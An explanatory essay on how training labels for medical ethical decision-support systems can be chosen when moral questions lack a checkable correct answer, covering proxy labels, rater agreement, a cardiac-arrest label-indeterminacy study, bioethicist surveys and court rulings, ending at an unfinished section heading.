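# Training labels for ethical decision-support systems in medicine: why correct answers are missing and what can replace them

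## What a training label is and what it can record

An ethical decision-support system in medicine is a computer program that takes in the facts of a patient's case and returns advice on a moral question, such as whether to continue life support or accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Few programs exist for this purpose alone. Meier, Hein and colleagues knew of one earlier attempt when they presented their system, METHAD, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). That attempt was a prototype that at first handled only competent patients who refuse beneficial treatment. General-purpose language models now answer such questions too, and researchers have begun to audit the answers, as in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*.

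People who train an ethical decision-support system need a set of cases with an answer attached to each, and people who test one usually want the same. For most medical software, the answers come from biopsies, blood tests or the later course of an illness. Moral questions usually can't be settled this way, so developers instead use court rulings, surveys, ethics committees' advice or patients' own choices, which record different things.

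### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a developer fits a model to examples that each come with a given answer. Each example has an input, x, and a label, y. In a medical ethics dataset x might be a list of numbers: the patient's age, the estimated chance of recovery, a 1 or a 0 for whether the patient can make decisions. The label y might be 1 for "treat" and 0 for "do not treat". The model is a function f that turns x into an output f(x), here a number between 0 and 1, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. Training is a search for weights that bring the outputs close to the labels across all the examples. A common measure of closeness is the average squared error over n examples:

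average squared error = (1/n) × the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all examples

Suppose the model outputs 0.7 for one patient. If the label is 1, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and training reduces it by raising the output. If the label is 0, the squared error is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and training lowers the output, with a stronger push because the error is more than five times as large. The patient, the facts and the model are the same in both calculations, so the label alone determines the direction of the correction. It is also the only part of the arithmetic that represents right or wrong.

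The same arithmetic applies to outputs between 0 and 1. If ten cases have identical inputs, and six are labeled 1 ("treat") and four are labeled 0, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0.6. This is the share of "treat" labels among the ten cases, though a reader could easily mistake it for a degree of moral confidence.

After training, the developer measures the model's performance on a test set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of the training. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do poorly on these cases. But the test can't reveal a bad choice of label, because the test labels normally come from the same source as the training labels, and a model that reproduces that source's mistakes will score well.

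### Ground truth and stand-in labels

Labels can work well in cancer diagnosis. In *Endometrial whole-slide images dataset for detection of malignancy in endometrial biopsies*, Mohammadi, Fell and colleagues (2025) released 2,909 scanned slides of tissue from the lining of the womb. Each slide's main label is "malignant", "other or benign", or "insufficient", which means too little tissue for a diagnosis. Pathologists and biomedical scientists in Glasgow annotated the slides and resolved discrepancies by consensus review. When the team rechecked the existing labels, they changed about 5%, possibly because a freshly cut slice did not show the same disease as the original, or because someone had recorded the original label wrongly.

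Those corrections were possible because the cells in the tissue are either malignant or not, whatever the pathologist thinks, and a further slice or a second look can expose a mistake. A ground truth is an answer that is correct independently of the labeller and can be checked, at least in principle. The pathologist's label is only evidence of it. *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies*, which used the same slides to train a classifier, calls its own annotations a gold standard but not a perfect ground truth. The labels also depend partly on convention. The Glasgow team filed hyperplasia with atypia, an abnormal growth that is not yet invasive, under "malignant" because it carries a high risk and pathologists need to catch it.

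A tissue sample can show whether a tumor is malignant, but not whether doctors should treat the patient. Meier and colleagues point out that ethical situations rarely have objectively correct solutions, yet supervised training requires a definite answer for each case. Waiting for the outcome doesn't provide one. If doctors stop a ventilator and the patient dies, the death does not prove that stopping was wrong, just as three more weeks of life on the machine would not prove that continuing was right. The developer therefore uses a stand-in label, a recorded judgment or choice that replaces the missing ground truth.

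Proxy labels are common outside ethics too. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates what decision-makers care about, which nobody observes directly, from the proxy recorded in the database. For example, a hospital may want to know a patient's medical need but train its model on the cost of past care. Cost understates need for patients who need much care and have received little, and the paper cites earlier work in which a poor choice of label produced racial disparities in access to health resources. Someone could get a better measure of need by examining the patients, but a moral question has no agreed better measure because people dispute the underlying quantity itself.

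*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a closely related problem, label indeterminacy, in which at least some of the true labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions, so there is no principled way to choose among them. Its case study is the prediction of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have woken up. A label for whether the doctors should have withdrawn it depends on that unknown fact and also on disputed values.

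### One patient, five possible labels

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman lies unconscious in intensive care on a ventilator. She has no advance directive, a document stating ahead of time which treatments she would accept. Her son wants the ventilation continued, but her doctors think it is futile. The dataset has one empty cell for this patient, and the developer must enter 1 for "continue" or 0 for "stop".

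Many clinicians would begin with the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Respect for autonomy means considering what the woman would want. Beneficence concerns whether the ventilator does her any good, and non-maleficence whether it harms her, for instance by prolonging distress. Justice concerns the fair distribution of resources, which matters if another patient needs the bed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, all four bind only prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The principles have no fixed ranking, and Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any ranking would last.

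Beauchamp and Childress propose resolving conflicts between principles by balancing them. *Compassionate Principlism* retells their example of a docter who has promised to take her son to the library and then faces a patient in need. She considers how urgent each claim is and whether a colleague could step in, and she puts the patient first if the patient is likely to die without her. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry object that this leaves too much room for intuition. Beauchamp and Childress reply that they meant to supply only a practical framework, not a complete theory. The criticism is hard to answer when labelling a dataset, because two labellers can accept all four principles, weigh them differently, and enter opposite labels for the woman on the ventilator.

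So the developer has to choose the target, meaning what the label is supposed to record, before asking anyone for a number. At least five targets are available.

The most ambitious thing a label could record is the morally right answer. Most people would hope to get this from an ethical adviser, but no archive contains it. Anyone who writes such a label is recording their own considered judgment or an answer derived from a theory that others reject.

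A label could instead record what a court would permit, which depends on the country. Because a court might permit the doctors to stop and also permit them to continue, the label would need at least two entries, one for whether stopping is lawful and one for whether continuing is.

If the target is public approval, the label is naturally a percentage. For example, 55% of respondents might say they would keep the ventilator on. That figure is specific to the population surveyed, the time of the survey, and the description of the patient.

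The target could also be the advice of a clinical ethics committee, a hospital group that advises on morally difficult patient cases. (Research ethics committees, by contrast, review proposed studies.) A clinical ethics committee might well suggest another week of ventilation and then a fresh assessment, which is sensible advice but can't be recorded as a 1 or a 0.

Finally, the label could record what the patient would have chosen. Meier and colleagues describe an order that many legal systems and medical guidelines follow. A valid and applicable advance directive comes first. Without one, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, the decision rests on what best serves the patient's interests by general standards. The woman has no directive, so her son may speak for her, but under this rule his role is to report her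 values, not his own wishes. Only a statement like "she would have wanted this" bears on the label, not "I want her kept alive." There may well be a fact about what she would have preferred, but nobody can ask her.

These answers can all differ for the same patient. She might have refused the ventilator, while the committee advises another week on it, the court allows either course and a majority of the public favours continuing. All four answers can be reported accurately because they respond to different questions. A system fitted to one set of answers therefore supports a different claim from a system fitted to another.

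| Target of the label | Claim that good results would support | Test that the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The morally right answer | The system gives correct moral advice | No direct test; only indirect checks, such as whether it treats like cases alike |
| What a court would permit | The system predicts lawful options in one jurisdiction | Later rulings from the same jurisdiction |
| What the public would approve | The system predicts opinion in one population | A new survey of that population |
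| What a committee would advise | The system predicts the advice of similar committees | New cases that committees decide without seeing the system's output |
| What the patient would have chosen | The system predicts individual treatment choices | Choices by people who can still state them |

Labels collected for one row are easily mistaken for support for a claim in another. Meier and Hein (2023) avoid this mistake in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*. When describing the training data, they grant that committee decisions are not morally objective either, and they state the goal as replicating the recommendations that advisory bodies typically issue. High agreement with committees would be good evidence that a system had reached that goal, but it would be evidence of correct moral advice only to someone who already had reason to think the committees were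 usually right.

### How the question changes the answer

What labellers write down depends on the wording of the question as well as the choice of target. An experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on the idea that designers can avoid moral judgment by asking doctors only a factual question, such as "Is this treatment futile?", and then applying a rule such as "stop futile treatment" to their answers.

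The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people judged the facts of each item, such as whether a meal had a high sugar content, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves. Another twenty people per item saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

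The two procedures gave different labels, which suggests that judging a violation is not just a matter of spotting the facts. The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. For meals, the labels differed significantly on 37.8% of the images, and on about 63% of those where labellers disagreed noticeably about the facts. To test whether people who saw the rule simply had more context, the researchers told a further group what the judgment was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or a school, but the difference remained. Models trained on the factual labels found too many violations, and the loss in performance was comparable to or larger than the loss from noisy labels or a smaller dataset.

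The participants were online workers judging photographs of lunches and dogs, and doctors with a dying patient may behave quite differently. I would not assume that the gap has the same size, or even the same direction, in a hospital. The experiment does show that a label for a fact behind a decision is a poor substitute for a label for the decision itself, even when the rule connecting them is much simpler than the rules in medical ethics.

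### Measuring agreement with kappa

Since stand-in labels are judgments, it matters whether a second labeller would have entered the same thing. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two people agree. It flatters them, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa, a statistic that comes in several versions, removes the part expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

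The numerator is the agreement beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that the denominator is what the numerator would be if the raters agreed perfectly. A kappa of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests working out chance agreement for Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, by imagining that each rater tosses a biased coin. The coin lands on "treat" exactly as often as that rater says "treat". Chance agreement is the probability that the two coins match. This probability depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are, as two invented pairs of raters show. Each pair labels 100 cases and agrees on 70.

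| | Both raters say "treat" in 50% of cases | Both raters say "treat" in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where both say "treat" | 35 | 65 |
| Cases where both say "do not treat" | 35 | 5 |
| Cases where they disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

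Nearly all the agreement between the raters who say "treat" 80% of the time comes from how common that answer is. Each says "do not treat" in 20 cases, but they agree on only five of these, and chance alone would have produced four. A model trained on such labels would get almost no reliable information about when to stop treatment, which is the question in dispute for the woman on the ventilator.

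However, kappa can be low even when raters are careful. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that it can fall close to 0 with 85% observed agreement if the cases are very similar. One unusual rater can also lower it. In their example, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings on average, with a kappa of 0.45. One obstetrician calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. Publishing each rater's rate for each label alongside kappa is worthwhile because it lets readers tell these situations apart.

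In *Detection of malignancy in whole slide images of endometrial cancer biopsies*, three pathologists separately labelled 295 of the tissue slides and reached an average kappa of 0.95 for the main categories and 0.89 for the finer ones. Experts in ethics often disagree far more, but even a kappa of 0.95 among ethicists would not mean the same thing, because three ethicists with the same training might share a blind spot and there would be no equivalent of another tissue slice to reveal it.

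For the language-model audit, three researchers independently tagged each of 60 cases with a difficulty level and the ethical principles involved. They saved these ratings for the reliability analysis before settling the final tags by discussion. If they had kept only the final tags, nobody could have calculated how much they had disagreed.

### Criteria for comparing sources of labels

A developer choosing between courts, surveys, committees and patients can start by asking what authority each source has on the question at hand. A competent patient has authority over her own treatment because it is her body. A court has authority because the law grants it, and a committee perhaps because of its members' experience and the care they take. Each kind of authority is limited. The patient's, for example, does not extend to how a hospital should allocate its intensive-care beds.

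A source's authority is of little use without fit, the match between what the source decided and what the system will be asked. A judge who rules on whether doctors followed the proper procedure has not decided whether the ventilator should stay on. Neither has an ethics committee that was asked only how to mediate between a family and the staff.

Datasets with more detail per case tend to have fewer cases. The median scenario in the language-model audit is 18 words long, the same length as this example: "An unconscious 82-year-old has no advance directive; her son wants ventilation continued, but her doctors consider it futile." The example leaves out her chance of waking, any signs of pain, what she used to say about being kept on machines, and how well her son knows her. Labellers must imagine these details, and different labellers will imagine different patients. Full case histories avoid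 this problem but take far longer to collect and read.

Small collections also make agreement hard to measure precisely. With five raters and 20 recordings, the 95% confidence interval around the obstetricians' kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67, which covers both poor and fairly good agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues also calculate how many cases a study would need to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, if 35% of the cases are abnormal. It would need 144 cases with three raters or 95 with eight, more than many ethics datasets contain.

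A source is consistent if it would give the same label again, to the same case next month or to a similar case from another hospital. Kappa measures consistency when several raters label the same cases. It can seldom be calculated from archives, because usually a single court or committee decided each case, once. A developer can then ask new raters to label a sample of the old cases, though they will have only the written record and not the original discussion.

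The last criterion, which cases get recorded, is easy to overlook because the dataset doesn't show what is missing. Guerdan and colleagues discuss the problem of selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Moral disputes go through a similar filter. If the woman's son accepts the doctors' view on the second day, no committee meets and no court hears the case. If he keeps objecting, the case may reach the committee and, if he also has money and a lawyer, perhaps a judge. A dataset built from committee or court records will therefore contain few families who gave way, though the hospital may treat far more of them than families who fought.

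## Why moral questions in medicine rarely have a settled answer

The son of the woman on the ventilator may disagree with her doctors about facts or about values. If he thinks she will wake up and they think she won't, they disagree about a fact. If they all put her chance of waking at 5%, they may still disagree about whether that chance is worth weeks of intensive care. This is a disagreement about values, which no brain scan will resolve. Perhaps neither side is wrong, because two more weeks of ventilation and a peaceful death now are both defensible choices for her.

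A missing label looks the same in the dataset whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the facts are unknown, the developer needs better evidence, if anyone can get it. If people disagree about values, the developer has to decide whose values the label records. If several answers are defensible, more evidence and better labellers won't help, because the dataset allows only one answer per case.

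### Unknown facts: recovery after cardiac arrest

More than 150,000 Americans a year are admitted to hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and around 70% of them die there. Many are in a coma, and waking can take several days. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so the doctors' prediction comes true even if the patient would have woken with more time.

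Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Jonathan Elmer examined what this does to a dataset in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*. They used the records of 2,676 patients from one American academic hospital and counted patients as recovered if they could follow spoken commands and left hospital alive. For 1,026 patients (38.3%), the outcome is known because nobody withdrew treatment. The other 1,650 (61.7%) died after treatment was withdrawn, so their labels are indeterminate.

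The researchers filled the gap with an unusual resource, ratings from a panel of 38 leading experts convened for Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. In one-hour video sessions, small groups of experts reviewed about four cases and could ask questions. Each expert then independently rated each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued, on a seven-point scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". For 1,428 of the patients, three experts gave a rating. The researchers turned the ratings into soft labels, which record a degree instead of a yes or no. They used the top of each band, so a "small chance", defined as 5% to 10%, became 0.10.

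They then trained the same type of model ten times, changing only how they handled the patients whose outcomes were unknown. The last column below shows the share of those patients whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to withdraw treatment.

| Label for a patient who died after withdrawal | Assumption behind it | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
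|---|---|---|
| None; leave the patient out | Outcomes are missing at random | 30.1% |
| None, but give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | Every kind of patient sometimes stays on life support, and no unrecorded factor influenced the decision | 31.0% |
| 0, "would not have recovered" | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| The outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | The measure of similarity captures what matters | 23.4% |
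| All three expert ratings, each with a third of the weight | All ratings deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
| The average rating | An average of the experts' views is meaningful | 6.9% |
| The highest rating | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
| The highest rating if all three fall on the same side of 1%; otherwise none | Experts who agree are right, and disagreement carries no information | 10.9% |
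| The highest rating if all three are 1% or less; otherwise none | Experts who agree that a case is hopeless are right | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weight for similar patients with known outcomes | The same | 42.7% |

The ten models performed almost equally well on the patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

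Among the patients with unknown outcomes, however, 323 (19.6%) had a predicted chance of 1% or less from at least one model and more than 10% from another. Rescaling the predictions would not remove the conflict, because the models also ranked the patients differently. Of these patients, 74 were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. One patient had a predicted chance of over 70% when the label was the highest expert rating and under 5% when it came from the most similar patient. For another patient, the same two methods gave the opposite result.

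Some of the spread comes from the design. Using the top of each band raises the panel's labels, and midpoints would have given more pessimistic predictions. The data cannot settle that choice either. The extreme methods are not far-fetched, since the researchers say that assuming every withdrawal was correct is ubiquitous in biomedical research.

The uncertainty probably varies between patients. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, which describes a German cohort, cites a large study with no false positives when any two kinds of test indicated a poor prognosis. For such patients, "would not have recovered" is a fairly safe label. But doctors treating the German cohort also limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate, and any label for those patients is much closer to a guess.

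All of this concerns a factual question with a yes-or-no answer. Schoeffer and his co-authors suggest predicting something that people can record, such as how experts assessed similar cases. Changing the target this way would give the developer usable labels, but the doctors would still have to decide what to do with a 5% chance.

### Contested values: two surveys of bioethicists

If moral questions in medicine had settled answers, one would expect bioethicists to agree on them. Leah Pierson, Sophie Gibert and colleagues looked for such agreement in the Views in Bioethics Survey, reported in *Bioethicists Today* (2024). They tried to contact everyone who had presented at the 2021 or 2022 conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities or who was affiliated with an American bioethics training programme. According to Pierson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, 824 of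 the 1,713 people they contacted (48%) completed the survey.

In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) set Pierson's results beside those of their own survey of 200 scholars, recruited from bioethics journals' authors, editors and board members. Their respondents rated 60 statements on a five-point scale. The two surveys' questions often differ in wording, so the rows below compare topics rather than identical items.

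| Topic | 824 American bioethicists | 200 journal authors and editors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | Strongest consensus in the survey: clinicians may not give life-saving care to a capable adult who has refused it | 95% would let patients refuse beneficial treatment |
| Abortion | 87% call it permissible | 77.5% call it permissible; 20.5% disagree |
| Help with dying | 59% would permit clinicians to help patients end their own lives | 73.5% call voluntary active euthanasia permissible |
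| Disability | 59% say blindness would be a disadvantage even in a justly designed society; 40% blame unjust design | 61.5% reject the view that disability is a mere difference; 26.5% accept it |
| Research on great apes | No matching question | 33% call it permissible; 52% disagree |

Bioethicists agree on more than their field's reputation might suggest, and small changes to a question can shift their answers considerably. In Pierson's survey, 82% accepted selecting embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, but only 22% accepted selecting them for traits such as eye colour. Just 15% accepted payment for organs. But a 59% majority for assisted dying does not justify giving it a training label of 1, as if the question were settled.

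Räsänen and his co-authors found the deepest divisions over transgender issues. When asked whether doctors should be allowed to give puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria, 35% of respondents agreed, 33.5% disagreed, and 31.5% said they could not say or did not know the issue well enough. This last group matters for labelling because its members may lack facts rather than convictions, and a form with only "yes" and "no" would have made them choose one.

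Survey answers can also hide respondents' own uncertainty. In the discussion under Pierson's summary, several readers were startled that 63% of bioethicists had called preventing a death equally important at any age. Pierson pointed out that a related question drew more nuanced answers. She suspected that people who found it hard to choose between, say, a 1-year-old and a 25-year-old had answered "equally important" because they were unsure. If so, a developer who took the answers at face value would have labelled that uncertainty as a belief that age doesn't matter.

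Bioethicists also bring prior commitments to individual questions. Pierson and colleagues found that respondents' general normative views predicted their answers on specific issues. Räsänen and colleagues found that 75% of theists disagreed that voluntary active euthanasia is permissible, compared with 3.7% of atheists. The corresponding figures for abortion were 60.5% and 10%.

These percentages make it possible to work out how much depends on who fills in the labels. Suppose a developer picks three labellers at random and enters the majority view on euthanasia. If all three come from a group in which a share p disagrees that it is permissible, the chance that at least two of them disagree is:

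3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is about 84% for theists (p = 0.75) and about 0.4% for atheists (p = 0.037). Each panel would look consistent to its own members.

The American respondents were also unrepresentative of the country. Kusterbeck reports that 87% called themselves liberal to some degree, 4.5% called themselves conservative, and 81% were white. They were more likely than the public to accept abortion and less likely to accept payment for organ donors. Pierson suggests that years of study may have changed their minds, or that the field may attract people who already held such views. Only the first explanation would give a developer a reason to prefer their labels, and a single survey can't establish which is correct.

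Toby Schonfeld, president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, doubts that the results represent even the profession's views. In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (Schonfeld, 2024), she writes that the analysis used responses from 515 people and that the recruitment probably favoured academics. By one estimate, as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in American hospitals, and nobody knows much about their views. She also notes that Pierson's team never claimed to show which views are valid.

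### Why nobody can check a moral label

When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a pathologist can examine the tissue to find out who is right. If one dermatologist is right in 90 of 100 such disputes, the hospital has good reason to trust that doctor about the next mole, even before the biopsy. No laboratory test can show which of two ethicists is right about whether to stop a ventilator, so after 100 disputes the hospital will know how often each ethicist recommended stopping but not how often either was right.

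The philosopher Sarah McGrath built an argument on this difference in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008), and *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019) sets it out in steps. Suppose you think a train leaves at quarter past the hour and your friend thinks it leaves at half past. If you have no more reason to think she is mistaken than to think you are, you don't know when the train leaves. McGrath argues that people's views on hotly contested moral questions aren't knowledge either, because they have no more reason to think their opponents are mistaken than to think they themselves are.

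McGrath allows exceptions for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and for beliefs that identifiable experts support. Weather forecasters qualify as experts because anyone can compare their past forecasts with the weather. To identify a moral expert in the same way, people would need what she calls an "independent check", one that is not itself seriously controversial. But there is no agreed list of right answers to contested moral questions that could serve as this check.

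The lack of a settled answer is worse for a dataset than having some wrong labels. When doctors label moles, a developer can tolerate many mistakes, because a sample of biopsies will show how common they are and which doctors make them. With moral labels, the developer cannot estimate the error rate or find out whose labels deserve more weight.

One objection is that people can dispute any check. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll point to pastors who believe that the earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils as misleading evidence. If a check must be uncontroversial, they argue, McGrath's reasoning would imply that nobody knows the earth is old. Cosker-Rowland replies that the pastors' theory needs an extra kind of entity to explain the same evidence, which is an independent reason to prefer the geologists' view. The same reply applies to moles, because someone could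 insist that a biopsy is deceptive only by assuming that something extra exists, which the pathologist's explanation doesn't need. In the ventilator dispute, neither side is obviously making such an assumption.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, raises an objection more useful to a developer, that people can sometimes tell that one side is less reliable without being able to identify an expert. For example, abolitionists had good reason to think that money distorted the judgment of people with a financial interest in the slave trade, and later generations know that many of the racist claims used to defend slavery were false. McGrath accepted the point about financial interests but asked whether one side of any current controversy depends so plainly on bias, bad arguments or false information.

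Even so, a developer can apply Sherman's point to individual labels. A relative who will inherit, a manager who needs the bed and a labeller who misread the prognosis are all poor sources for the morally right answer. Removing their labels would probably improve the dataset, but well-informed people with nothing to gain would still disagree about some cases, and those are the cases where a hospital would most like advice.

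McGrath told Pierson and Gibert, in the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, that deferring to someone on a moral question is in principle no more problematic than deferring on a scientific one. She does not conclude that moral expertise is impossible, but the difficulty is knowing whom to defer to.

### What realism, anti-realism and pluralism imply for a label

Whether a correct label exists, even if nobody can verify it, depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, "the doctors should continue" is true or false in the same way as "the tissue is malignant". Each label is an attempt to measure a real moral fact, so labellers who disagree cannot all be right.

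Realists also have an explanation for the disagreement. They trace many moral disputes to self-interest, prejudice, a lack of systematic reflection or disagreements about ordinary facts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Disagreement*, 2021). Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is still young, so later agreement remains possible. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) concludes that some arguments from disagreement against realism clearly fail and that the others pose a challenge realists may well be able to meet.

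If moral realists are right, a developer should exclude labellers with a stake in the outcome and give the rest the full medical facts and time to think. This should bring the labels closer to the truth, but the developer would have no way to measure how far off they still were.

Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, but they disagree about what a moral judgment is, and this affects what a label means. J. L. Mackie held that there are no moral facts. If he is right, developers have no facts to record in a column headed "morally right answer". *Epistemology Moral* (2014) discusses this claim alongside a weaker one, that people could not discover the moral facts even if there were any. If either claim is true, no one could certify a developer's labels as correct.

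Non-cognitivists think that to judge something wrong is to have an attitude towards it, such as dislike, and not a belief that could be true. A label can record an attitude as long as the dataset records whose it is. Relativists think that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a person's or a group's standards. Under some versions, one labeller's "continue" and another's "stop" for the same woman can both be true, so the dataset needs an extra column for the standards behind each answer. Critics object that this turns real disagreements into merely apparent ones, and the son and the doctors do act as though they disagree about the same thing.

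Anti-realism rules out the morally right answer as a training target, but developers can still use other targets, such as public approval or committee advice.

Value pluralism creates a different difficulty because it holds that several things matter in their own right, such as a longer life, freedom from suffering and control over one's own body, and that they cannot all be reduced to one value. Many pluralists also think that no common scale ranks these values in every case. A pluralist can also be a realist and think it objectively true that continuing and stopping are both acceptable for the woman on the ventilator.

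In that case a label of 1 for "continue" misdescribes her situation. If the model then outputs 0, the squared error is (0 − 1)² = 1, the largest possible penalty, for acceptable advice. A label of 0.5 is hardly better, because it could mean that her chance of waking is even, that half the labellers said "continue", or that both courses are defensible. Doctors would respond to the first by ordering more tests, to the second by finding out what divides the labellers, and to the third by leaving the choice to her or to someone who can speak for her.

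Averaging over different values is also doubtful in itself. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* warns that an "average expert" is meaningless if experts disagree because of fundamentally different worldviews. If one expert thinks life must always be prolonged and another thinks only comfort matters, a rating halfway between theirs represents a view neither holds. Separate labels for continuing and stopping treatment, like those needed for court rulings, would describe the case more accurately.

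Many bioethicists seem to allow for more than one course of action in practice. In a survey by Räsänen et al., 73.5% accepted voluntary active euthanasia, and 81% thought medical staff should have the right to refuse to take part in it or in assisted suicide. At least 54.5% of respondents must hold both views, since the two figures add up to 154.5%. These respondents need not be pluralists, because one can defend a colleague's right to refuse while thinking the refusal mistaken. But a single label for "should this doctor carry out the request?" would leave out part of what most respondents believe.

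### Easy cases and disputed diagnoses

Many moral questions in medicine are easy, however. If a competent adult understands a treatment and refuses it, for example, doctors should not force it on her. The American bioethicists agreed most strongly on this point, and 95% of the scholars in the other survey accepted something very similar. McGrath's argument does not apply to such cases, because she makes an exception for widely shared beliefs.

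Agreement supports a moral label less strongly than a biopsy supports a diagnosis. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* sensibly argues that the most popular answer is not always the best justified, but that robust and consistent judgments can count as one reason in its favour, which other reasons may defeat. Many other reasons support respecting a competent adult's refusal of treatment, so a developer can label that case with some confidence.

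Clinicians can disagree about whether a patient is competent to refuse treatment. Relias Media's *Medical Providers’ Views Vary on Refusals of Life-Sustaining Treatment* describes a survey by Harter and colleagues that asked 714 medical providers about patients who refuse life-sustaining treatment. Behavioural health providers questioned the patients' capacity to decide more often than surgeons and other providers did. Providers also doubted capacity more when patients refused life-saving surgery than when they asked to have a pacemaker switched off. Two clinicians can therefore accept the same rule about refusal but enter opposite labels, because only one of them thinks the rule applies.

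In a teaching case from the Center for Practical Bioethics, a patient clearly refuses blood transfusions and will probably die without treatment. Her family says the refusal does not reflect a deep or stable religious conviction and consents to surgery on her behalf. Her doctor worries that her capacity may be impaired. Even if everyone involved agreed that doctors must respect a competent refusal, they would still need an ethics consultation to decide whether her refusal was competent.

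Easy cases can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 test cases are easy, and that a system gets all of them right but answers the other 20 by tossing a coin. It will match about 90 of the 100 labels. The cardiac arrest models had a similar weakness because they were scored only on patients with known outcomes, so their scores did not reveal the conflicts in other cases. Easy cases are more useful as a minimum requirement. A system that advises doctors to override a refusal by a plainly competent patient has failed, whatever its overall score. Passing that test does not show that the system can handle a case like that of the woman on the ventilator.

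The other reply is that medicine also manages without certainty. Researchers often treat expert panels as the gold standard for difficult diagnoses, and the cardiac arrest study shows that even a factual question can be unanswerable for a particular patient. On this view, if developers may train a system on a panel's estimate of recovery, they may also train it on an ethics panel's advice.

Researchers have less evidence for deciding which ethicists to trust than for deciding which medical experts to trust. A researcher could ask the 38 cardiac arrest experts to predict recovery for patients whose outcomes are already on record, then give more weight to the experts who did well. The scores would be imperfect guides, because patients who stayed on life support differ from those who did not. Ethicists could take a similar test on easy cases, but nearly all of them would pass, so their scores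 would not show whose judgment to trust on hard ones.

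## Court rulings as labels

A judge's ruling on a patient's treatment has legal force whether or not anyone can show that judges are usually right about ethics. When a hospital and a family cannot agree about a ventilator, a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and makes an order. A higher court can overturn the ruling. A developer who uses published rulings as labels knows who gave each answer, when and why.

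*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that law should be a source of values for AI systems. Companies now mostly write the rules for their own systems, with little public input, whereas laws in a democracy come from institutions that people can accept even when they dislike a particular result. People may disagree about whether an act is morally right, but there is often a formal procedure for deciding whether it is lawful. Kolt and colleagues add that courts work out legal rules in detail through real disputes, and that the duty to give reasons lets others check a decision. Legislatures and courts also keep revising the law, so developers would not have to decide for themselves when the values need updating.

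Even so, they describe law as only a lower bound for safe and ethical AI. Law leaves many moral questions open, and strict obedience to it can be unjust. "Unlawful" is therefore a more informative training label than "lawful", because a hospital can rule out an unlawful option, but a lawful one may still be wrong.

### One ruling, coded step by step

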